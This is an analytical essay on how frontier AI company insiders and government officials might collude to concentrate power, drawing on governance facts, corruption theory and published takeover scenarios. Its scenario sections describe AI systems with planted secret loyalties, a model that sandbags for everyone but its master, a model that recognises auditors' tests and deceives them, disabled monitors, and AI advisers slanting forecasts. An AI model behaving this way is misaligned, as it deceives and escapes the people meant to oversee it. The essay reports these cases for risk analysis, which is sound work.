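# Collusion between AI company insiders and government officials to concentrate power

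## What collusion between AI companies and officials would mean

AI company leaders and government officials collude when they exchange advantages and escape the checks on one or both of them by hiding the exchange or closing it to everyone else. Arms makers, banks and telephone companies have also been accused of colluding with officials. AI makes such collusion more dangerous mainly because it might replace the people leaders depend on. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and senior executives in much the same way. Stead and Hobbs argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that AI systems loyal to a leader could do these people's work, so the leader would no longer need their consent. They define power as the ability to get one's preferred outcome even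 when others resist.

### The companies and the people who direct them

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable AI models, the large trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Few firms can afford to train them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Microsoft with OpenAI as examples. xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns, is also a frontier AI company.

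Fewer people control these firms than their size would suggest. The founders of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, hold 52.9% of its votes but less than a fifth of its economic value, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the public, that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, including the election of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), though a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can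 replace them at any time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both boards.

An insider is anyone whose position gives them influence over how a lab builds, uses or shares its models. This includes founders and chief executives, but also the engineer who decides which accounts can access an unreleased model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs use their models before release, describes a hypothetical case that requires only an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next system. An AI-enabled coup could start with a group like this.

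The central figures on the government's side are the head of state or government and the officials who answer to that person, who together form the political executive. Company insiders and members of the political executive meet often and openly. For example, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit, and a commentary in ThePrint described them as peers of the heads of government there.

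### What each side can offer

Nearly everything the two sides might trade has an ordinary, lawful form and a form that should worry an overseer.

| Offer | Ordinary form | Worrying form |
|---|---|---|
| **From the company** | | |
| Models | A subscription on public terms | An unreleased version with fewer restrictions, for one office only |
| Computing power | Capacity at the usual price | Capacity set aside for an official's private project |
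| Data | Records that a court has ordered the firm to disclose | Users' conversations, on an informal request |
| Engineers | Staff on a published contract | A team working for a minister off the books |
| **From the government** | | |
| Contracts | An award after open competition | An award to a partner without competition |
| Secrecy | Classification of a real military secret | Classification of an embarrassing deal |
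| Legal immunity | A statute protecting every firm that obeys a lawful order | A private promise not to prosecute |
| Exemptions | A waiver for any firm that meets the conditions | A waiver for one firm and a refusal for its rivals |
| Force | Police protection for a data centre | Raids on a competitor or a critic |

The most distinctive thing an AI company could offer officials is probably privileged access, meaning the use of a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public and other branches of government cannot have. A company could also offer expertise. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, on cyber operations against China. Most labs do not own enough computing power to offer it on their own. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Amazon,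 Microsoft and Google hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a bargain over computing power might need a cloud company as a third partner.

According to the same essay in The Cairo Review, the labs need chips, electricity, permits, government purchases and access to foreign markets, and officials have a say over all of them.

### Four questions

The usual definition of corruption, abuse of public office for private gain, is too narrow here, because a president may obtain a surveillance tool and a chief executive a lenient regulator without either taking any money. Warren (2004), in *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?*, argued that this definition suits bureaucracies, where offices and rules are clear, but fails in politics, where people are still contesting what the rules should be. Warren's alternative definition, the subject of *Political Corruption as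 Duplicitous Exclusion* (2006), is "the secretive or deceptive exclusion of those affected by decisions" (as quoted on the website City Ethics) from influence over those decisions. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, likewise distinguishes institutional corruption from bribery and similar crimes.

Economists analyse collusion as a problem of supervision. An owner who cannot watch a worker hires a supervisor to do it. If the worker gains 10 from a fault that stays hidden, the worker can offer the supervisor up to 10 for silence, so the owner has to make reporting the fault worth more than that to the supervisor. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information through an organisation. With AI, supervision could run in both directions. Officials are supposed to supervise the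 company on the public's behalf, while the company's engineers may see what a ministry asks the company's model to do. Either could therefore be bribed to hide the other's misconduct.

These ideas yield four questions to put to any deal:

- Exchange: does each side get something because the other does?
- Exclusivity: could a rival company, or another branch of government, have had the same thing on the same terms?
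- Concealment: are the people with a duty to check either party ignorant of the terms?
- Weakened check: can some overseer do less to stop either party than before?

Collusion requires an exchange and a weakened check, plus either exclusivity or concealment. A public deal may therefore qualify if it is closed to others and weakens a check, while a contract kept from the public may be innocent if the right committee and the company's directors know its contents. In *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State*, the AI Now Institute accuses the US government and the largest AI firms of making exclusive procurement and land deals that keep power among a few players. If the accusation is correct, it establishes exchange and exclusivity, but showing collusion would still require identifying a check that the deals weakened.

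Five invented cases show the questions at work.

- Open tender: a tax authority advertises for a model to answer taxpayers' letters. Four labs bid, the authority publishes the bids, and the cheapest adequate one wins.
- Lobbying: a lab's registered lobbyists meet legislators and argue against a bill that would require safety tests.
- Forced order: a president uses an emergency law to make a lab supply its model without safeguards, and forbids the lab to tell anyone.
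- Nationalisation: a legislature votes to take over a lab, a court reviews the price paid to shareholders, and a public agency replaces the management.
- Secret bargain: a chief executive lends the president's staff an unreleased model, which they use to look for legal pretexts against opponents. In return they drop an antitrust case and deny a rival the permits for a data centre. Neither the company's directors nor the legislature hear of it.

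| Case | Exchange | Exclusive | Concealed | Weakens a check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | Yes | No | No | No | Ordinary contracting |
| Lobbying | No | No | No | Possibly | Influence |
| Forced order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coercion |
| Nationalisation | No | Yes | No | Possibly | Public takeover |
| Secret bargain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Collusion |

Lobbying becomes an exchange when a donation comes with an understanding about a vote. It can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture doesn't require a bargain, since an agency may drift into it by relying on companies for information and hiring from their staff. Capture also refers to a gain for industry, whereas in collusion the official gains power too.

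Nationalisation gets a "no" under exchange because the insiders lose their posts and the shareholders are forced to sell. If the founders had quietly kept their jobs in return for helping the president's campaign, the takeover would be a cover for collusion. Nationalisation can also happen gradually. The essay in The Cairo Review describes a scale that starts with reporting duties, moves through conditions on release to classified work and government priority over computing capacity, and ends with seizure. According to the essay, the United States is moving along this scale but is not close to formal ownership. A step along the scale need not be collusive, but each one gives officials another permission to grant or refuse, and so something else to trade.

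### When coercion looks like collusion

An outsider might not be able to tell the forced order from the secret bargain, though the two differ sharply in theory. In both cases, the outsider might see a president's office with a model nobody else has and a company that declines to comment.

In principle, an offer leaves the company better off than if the official had never contacted it, while a threat leaves it worse off. But when an official drops an investigation after the company cooperates, it can be hard to tell which was made. Dropping the investigation was a favour if it had merit, and the end of a threat if the official invented it to apply pressure. Only someone with the investigators' file could tell the difference, and perhaps even they couldn't.

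The law blurs the line further, because a power to compel companies can work largely through rewards. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government direct private industry. Officials used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic and later to build supply chains for strategic minerals. According to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, they usually did this by making the desired conduct profitable.

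It can be hard to tell why a lab joins an arrangement that officials call voluntary. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a route by which labs may let the government examine certain models before release. The Cairo Review notes that several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect such access. A lab might take part to win favour, to avoid punishment or to have its security flaws found, and its conduct would look much the same in each case.

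Coercion and collusion can each turn into the other. A lab that yields to a threat may receive a large contract as consolation, hire people to carry it out, and end up with its own reasons to hide the arrangement from its directors. A company that willingly does an official a secret favour gives that official leverage over it. The useful evidence is therefore about the sequence of events: who made the first approach, whether the company objected or sued, and whether it kept its gains after the pressure ended.

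### The overseers

The people inside a company who might notice collusion are its directors, shareholders, auditors and employees. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats the episode as a sign that such oversight mechanisms may be weaker than they appear. The episode also suggests that employees have more power than it seems, although in this case they used it to support the chief executive.

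OpenAI's nonprofit board now has firmer powers on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. However, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In the opinion piece *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the campaigner Bracy objects that the company's articles give the nonprofit sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them. It is unclear whether lending a model to a president's staff would count as such a decision.

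Anthropic gives employees a narrow formal role. When the trust picks one designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a TechCrunch report. The trust has been hard to inspect. The agreement governing it was not public in early October 2026, before the company published its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous writer loops.

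Ordinary shareholders can do little where founders control the vote. Glass Lewis found that in 2026 most independent shareholders at Alphabet and Meta backed proposals to give every share one vote. The proposals failed, with 31.2% of the total vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, because the founders outvoted them. Auditors might catch an unexplained payment, but they might miss early access to a model, which need not involve one.

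The checks on the government are legislatures, which control budgets and can summon witnesses; courts, which have to wait for somebody to bring a case; inspectors general, who investigate US departments from within; the press; and voters. California's attorney general is a check on both the company and the government, as a state official who has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit and does not answer to the president.

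A bargain between company insiders and government officials is hard for either side's overseers to check. Directors can question their chief executive but have no authority over the president's staff. If an official classifies the contract, directors without a security clearance cannot read it, and if a legislator asks about the model, the company can claim trade secrecy. The two sides can therefore shield each other from oversight, and that protection may be the main thing they exchange.

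### Evidence about something people hide

People who collude have every reason to hide the best evidence, and the cases that surface are those somebody leaked or bungled, so a shortage of exposed cases is weak evidence that collusion is rare. Public facts are hard to interpret because they also fit innocent explanations. A photograph with Lichtenberg's article shows Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg with President Trump outside the White House on 29 September 2026, but it establishes only that they were in contact. Similarly, suppose nine in ten colluding companies would donate to a president's fund, and so would eight in ten honest ones. With these invented figures, finding a donation would multiply the odds of collusion by only 9/8. Stead and Hobbs propose to assess the wider risk of concentrated power from historical cases, current trends and the likely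 effects of AI. Mixing sources is particularly useful for studying collusion because they go wrong in different ways. Statistics on politically connected firms can reveal a pattern without showing anyone's intent, which archives can reveal, though usually decades late and about older technology. Legal analysis can establish what officials would be able to hide, and tests can show how a model responds to an improper order, but not whether anyone would give one.

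## Scenarios in which company leaders and officials take power together

No small group has yet used AI to take over a country, so researchers have written fictional scenarios of how a few people might do it. A good scenario shows how each event could lead to the next, and which check would have to fail first. It cannot show how often such events would occur, because the author chose all of them. A detailed scenario also tends to seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

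### Doing without other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument behind many of these stories in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Stead and Hobbs, they start from the idea that leaders depend on people who can refuse them. They argue that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

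Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, next relies on a prediction that AI may come to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and may control robots that can fight in soldiers' place. One company could run millions of copies. A leader could then replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that would obey. The leader would not need to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. All this requires AI far more capable than anything available when the argument was published. Forethought goes on to identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

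An AI system has a singular loyalty when its makers openly design it to obey one person or a small group ahead of the law and the institution it serves. In Forethought's military example, this can arise without anyone plotting a coup. An army buys robots during a standoff with a rival power, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his or her orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The demand for obedience sounds reasonable because heads of state often command the armed forces, and in a crisis few people will want to delay a weapon over a hypothetical coup. A government that buys its AI from companies can get such a system only if an official asks for the loyalty and an insider agrees to build it, whereas a chief executive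 can get obedient systems within the company without any official's help.

A secret loyalty is an AI model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the user. Forethought expects company executives to be the most likely to benefit. In 2025, an executive would have needed engineers to do a lot of technical work to create a secret loyalty, and somebody would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do most of the research, the executive could have them do this work instead, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next until ministries and armies are using models that have it. Auditors might miss it if their own AI is weaker than the company's, or if the company withholds its training data. An official who wanted a secretly loyal model would normally need someone inside the company to plant the loyalty, while an executive only needs officials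 to buy the model, which they could do without knowing about the loyalty.

Exclusive access is the extreme form of privileged access, in which a handful of people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs, automated research and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading projects, and the leaders of each project could keep its best models for themselves. A chief executive might demand an unmonitored model to work faster, and a president might demand one on national security grounds. The president needs an insider's consent unless the government runs its own project or can compel a lab.

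In one of Forethought's illustrations, a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, and justifies emergency powers by staging a cyberattack that appears to come from a foreign power. Much of this is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the checks on the office, usually through legal means. Governments already have many powers they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

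Each risk factor makes the others easier to bring about. Openly obedient AI systems inside a company can plant secret loyalties. Someone with exclusive access to a strong AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient robots into the army and whether those robots would support a coup. A secretly loyal model can deliberately underperform for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full capabilities.

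Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus scenario combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives Dr Nathan Reeves broad authority over it. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, the adviser suggests building a hidden loyalty to him into every future system. Outside organisations test the systems but miss the hidden loyalty because they lack comparable AI. The military deploys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. Officials had wanted a single project for national security reasons, but that left them unable to check Reeves's work.

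Reeves uses the officials without making a deal with them, and most of this literature is also about one side acting alone. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson discusses executive coups, which a head of state leads, separately from corporate coups, and a deal between company leaders and officials doesn't fit well in either category.

### Project Fortress

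80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, describes the scenario closest to collusion in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*. In the scenario, a US company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models start to improve very quickly. Competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the US, so it puts all American AI development under Project Fortress, run by a classified Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

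80,000 Hours says much more about what Apex gets than what the officials get, so the third column of this table is partly inferred.

| Step | What Apex gains | What the officials gain | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029: the government puts US AI development under the council | Three seats, and a say over its American rivals | Control of a technology they feared China would lead | Competition between labs, and public scrutiny |
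| 2029: Apex supplies the council's systems and advisers | Influence over what other members know | Better analysis than the rest of government has | Independent advice |
| By 2032: AI companies generate most federal tax revenue | A state that cannot afford to harm the industry | A say over military AI purchases, infrastructure and the redistribution of income | The leverage of workers and taxpayers |
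| 2032: the president proposes to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, and the proposal dies | A combined company with 60% of the computing power used for US AI | The promise of staying ahead of China | Competition policy, and the president's own authority |
| By 2035: the two companies' systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options | Effective control of the council | Seats on a body whose decisions shape world markets | The council's votes, and the news media |

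The bargain happens in the first two steps, when officials get control of the technology and Apex gets seats and a privileged position as supplier. The arrangement is classified, excludes outsiders, and weakens several checks, so it would count as collusion even if everyone involved sincerely feared China.

Apex holds only three of the council's nine seats, too few to win a vote, but it has power because it supplies the information on which the other six members vote. When the president moves against the merger, the council's systems produce economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese lead, and nobody outside has a model good enough to show that the forecasts are slanted in Apex's favour. By then the officials still hold their seats but are no longer really partners, because the systems that advise them work for someone else. The deal began as an exchange, but some of the people who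 made it are now being deceived.

Forethought compares the tax step to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. A government funded by AI companies might similarly have less reason to keep citizens prosperous and more reason to keep the companies happy. This could happen without a conspiracy, but it would make one harder to resist.

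The scenario's main weaknesses are its omissions. It includes no response from Congress, which controls federal budgets, or from the courts, where a lab that lost its independence would have strong reason to sue. It also doesn't explain why six council members would let three others supply all their advice. A second supplier, chosen in 2029, might have exposed the slanted forecasts.

### A committee, or one man

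*AI 2027* offers an explanation for why nobody sues. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published the scenario in 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario has two endings. In one, AI escapes human control and kills almost everyone. In the other, a committee overseeing the leading company, OpenBrain, votes 6–4 to slow down because the company's newest model, Agent-4, may be pursuing goals of its own.

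The slowdown lets a Chinese lab catch up, so the president looks for more computing power at home and negotiates with the heads of the other US companies. They agree to a soft form of nationalisation, in which they don't go to court and accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure that balances chief executives against government officials, with the president above them. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

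No other scenario here contains such an explicit exchange. The courts don't act as a check because the people best placed to sue have taken positions in the new project instead. These executives also give away something that belongs partly to the shareholders of the trailing companies. The token payment is a poor return for the shareholders, while the executives who accepted it keep a share of power, so the deal bypasses the shareholders as well as the courts.

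*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's creators, warns that if AI does what its developers intend, power will by default end up with a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. The post expects this group to be too divided for outright dictatorship, but says its rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

In a later story from the same team, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the company's leader acts first. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive worries that the government will nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. Copies of a model called Agent-3 do most of the company's research by then, and he has a version that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. It tells him that it could plant a secret loyalty in the company's models if somebody disabled certain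 monitors and opened certain databases. He gets some of the permissions himself, and a few submissive employees grant him the rest because they believe they are helping with a confidential investigation into insider threats. In August he gives the order to plant the loyalty.

The president creates an oversight committee later that year, but by then Agent-4 serves the chief executive. It dissuades ambitious committee members from seizing more power. After lobbying by the committee and Agent-4's successor, the president uses the Defense Production Act in early 2028 to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. Suspicious rival chief executives win the right to audit the new model, but it recognises their tests and deceives them. OpenBrain's chief executive gains control of the government without a coup. Someone close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually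 replaces the other advisers with his own people until the president is a figurehead.

An outside observer would struggle to tell the two OpenBrain stories apart. In both, a president uses the same statute to concentrate computing power in one company, and a committee of officials and executives appears to be in charge. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials have made a deal. In the other story, the officials have been working from advice that one executive controls, and most of them believe the national security argument. Stopping the deal would have required someone outside the committee who could still go to court. A rule against anyone, however senior, using an unmonitored model or switching off the logs could have stopped the lone chief executive in the summer of 2027. AI Futures Project thinks an appropriately concerned government could manage this, and that it would be considerably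 easier than making sure AI has no bad goals of its own.

### How likely the experts think it is

Members of the AI Futures team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2% and 20%. These estimates are guesses by a few people who think about the subject full time, and they assume that AI itself doesn't take over. If AI takeover had a 40% chance, for example, the overall range would be 1.2% to 12%. The team says its estimates would be higher if rule by a small group also counted as dictatorship.

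A fair criticism of these scenarios is that they require several assumptions to hold at once. The chief executive scenario requires that developers succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, and that nobody else can tell what those goals are. AI Futures Project concedes that these two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to instil a goal that nobody can inspect. The scenario also requires one company and one country to have a commanding lead, and a chief executive who wants to rule. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole scenario would have a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6%.

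The reply is that many different scenarios end in a takeover. Forethought says its analysis makes no strong assumptions about how many leading projects there are, what political system the country has, or whether AI's goals match its developers' intentions. With the same invented numbers, five scenarios with nothing in common would have a 28% chance of producing at least one takeover, but if they shared three of their four conditions, the chance would be 12%. The real scenarios share a lot, above all the need for AI that can automate AI research, so each added scenario raises the total probability less than it would if the scenarios had nothing in common.

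*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks in general. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

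Power centralisation received an average of 18.0% on that top level (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), on the assumption that companies and governments add no new safeguards. Weapons and cyberattacks received 21.0%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the figure for power centralisation fell to 11%, while the figure for competition between AI developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert said power centralisation persists because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all participants named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

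The 18% covers the whole category of "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert could reach the catastrophic level by imagining $100 billion in economic harm without anyone seizing power. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that somebody seizes power, and still less of the chance of collusion. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their participants are specialists in AI risk, with no record of accurate forecasting, and that earlier research found such specialists more inclined than skilled forecasters to expect extreme outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The study is decent evidence that informed people take concentrated power seriously, but it provides little evidence about how power would become concentrated.

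Survey participants said developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, were mainly responsible for dealing with most of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues worry that both could weaken together, because competing developers are tempted to press governments for looser rules. In a collusive bargain, developers and governance bodies would weaken each other deliberately.

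### What might stop it

Rival companies are the most obvious obstacle to a joint takeover. AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months over its American rivals, and accepts that a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if several teams stayed close in capability. 80,000 Hours adds that the feedback loop from automated research might be weak, which would let companies that are behind catch up, or that cheaper methods might produce more frontier companies. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with one leading project but still serious with several.

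Competition probably protects better against a lone chief executive than against one with friends in government. In Project Prometheus, Project Fortress and both OpenBrain stories, a government concentrates power, and no company gets rid of its rivals by selling a better product. An official partner can give a company the power to remove close competitors, so a small lead may make such a partner more attractive. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed spreading power across more companies and countries, delaying superintelligence until 2040, and forcing labs to be more transparent, according to Axios. If governments enforced the delay, they would gain a good deal of new power over the labs, and somebody would have to monitor how they used it.

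Staff could also refuse to help, which in the scenarios is a strong check only while the company needs them. OpenBrain's chief executive is too nervous to ask his engineers for help, which suggests that they would have been a real obstacle a year earlier. His plan works only because AI already does most of their jobs. AI Futures Project is unsure whether one person or a small group would find a takeover easier. A group can subvert the company from more positions and leaves fewer people to blow the whistle, but strong AI may make human allies largely unnecessary. A bargain with officials is also risky because each side has to trust the other with the secret.

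Resistance could also come from a much wider group, because almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar agreed that this was a strong objection when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her in December 2025, but gave several reasons why resistance might still fail. Events could move faster than institutions respond. People might mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption, or be busy with a war or mass unemployment. Large returns on investment could buy off much of the existing elite. Elections might also continue while a few people decided foreign policy and investment. Party insiders could use biased AI to pick the candidates, who would compete over state handouts. I am less sure that speed would help the plotters, because they would also have to coordinate across a company and a government before anyone noticed.

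The remaining objection is that AI itself is the greater danger. An AI system that seems to serve a chief executive may only be using him, and AI Futures Project says the two cases would look basically identical from the outside. Anyone planning a takeover would need great confidence in systems whose goals they couldn't inspect, which might deter some of them. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point. Forethought replies that misaligned AI doesn't rule out a human coup, since a plotter who was wrong about the AI might succeed for a while before it took over. Some measures help against both dangers. For instance, an audit for hidden goals could find a loyalty that an executive planted or one that arose by accident.

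Some measures may reduce one danger while increasing another. AI Futures Project expects that if AI proves hard to control, governments will have to slow development and supervise companies closely, which would make a takeover by a chief executive less likely. But 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power. Putting executives and officials on the same committee, as in Project Fortress and *AI 2027*, doesn't solve this problem, because the members who would need to notice a corrupt bargain could make one themselves.

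## Why the partners need each other and why they may not trust each other

A president who wants to escape the checks on the office commands soldiers and civil servants but has no frontier AI, while a lab's chief executive has the AI but no authority to put it in charge of an army. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, but to get loyal systems into the armed forces it would have to hide the loyalty from every tester, possibly for years, because someone might later examine a stored copy with better tools. A president, he says, could openly demand obedient military systems as part of the normal chain of command, but would have to interfere heavily in a lab's work to get exclusive access. Together they could avoid the hardest step that each would face alone. Political scientists and economists have studied similar bargains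 among generals, party bosses and oligarchs, and their theories suggest when such partnerships form and why they break down.

### The supporters a ruler has to pay

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

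The size of a leader's coalition affects how the leader spends money. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. With a coalition of 10, the leader can instead offer each supporter $100, which they will prefer. Once the coalition exceeds 50, each supporter's share of the cash falls below $20, so they will prefer the public good. In a coalition of 100, for example, each would get only $10.

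Both numbers affect supporters' loyalty. A challenger can promise rewards to supporters who defect, but once in office can replace them with anyone else in the selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S, which is 50% if the challenger needs 10 people out of 20, and 1% if the challenger needs 10 out of 1,000. When supporters are easy to replace, the current leader can keep them loyal with smaller rewards.

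AI that can run ministries and armies would shrink W, the number of supporters a ruler needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws on this theory to argue that loyal automated forces and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer people. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, similarly argues that AI could shrink the "minimum viable coalition" for a disruptive attack. It predicts that plotters will pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whoever controls access to the best AI. If the theory is right, a ruler with such AI would spend less on the public and more on a few insiders, and the AI's suppliers would be among the few people the ruler still had to pay.

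Supporters could demand more from a ruler if they were harder to replace. The model gives every supporter equal weight, which fits soldiers better than the head of the only lab with a certain capability. If a ruler needed just one of five equally good labs, a lab that defected would have a one-in-five chance of being chosen by the next ruler, so it might settle for little. Davidson likewise thinks that several competing companies could be in a weak position to refuse a president who wanted models without guardrails. So although competition makes a lone chief executive less dangerous, it may also make each lab easier for a president to recruit.

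Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method behind selectorate theory's main claims suffers from omitted variable bias, so effects attributed to coalition size may come from something else about democracy. This criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of rewards, but it weakens the claim that coalition size explains most of what democracies do better.

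### Making success look certain

Paying supporters keeps a ruler in office, but during a coup people have to choose sides within hours. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Officers mostly want to avoid fighting their comrades and to end up on the winning side, so they may back the side they expect others to back, even if they prefer the other one.

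Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that they broadcast a message that amounts to "we have already succeeded". Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

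How an AI-controlled drone behaves in a crisis depends largely on how its developers trained it and what the defence ministry asked for, possibly years earlier. It need not depend on which side other forces are expected to take. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A ministry could make inaction the default without any bad motive, because it sounds cautious. Earlier plotters had to bluff to get other forces to stand aside, but a company and an official working together could arrange this in advance through a procurement contract.

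The partners would still need to persuade the people whose cooperation they depended on. Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. The official would help with persuasion, since orders from a head of state sound more legitimate than orders from a company. Controlling the news may help less than Singh's theory implies. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups, including the 2016 attempt against Turkey's President Erdoğan, failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster.

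### Taking power by legal steps

Elected leaders can also gain power without a coup. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found only one democracy, Niger, in which an elected leader suspended the constitution outright between 2000 and 2013. Bermeo calls the slower method, in which elected leaders weaken checks on their power one by one, executive aggrandizement. Each change comes through a vote or a decree by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

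This method needs votes and many officials to apply the new rules. AI could replace many of the officials and might help win the votes, but the leader would still have to hold elections. Companies may help such a leader without ever joining a plot. Bermeo notes that Turkish media outlets often belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the 2013 Gezi Park protests. A lab with large government contracts might feel similar pressure. Its employees might also struggle to decide when to object. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) argues from sixteen cases that gradual abuses divide and disorient a leader's opponents.

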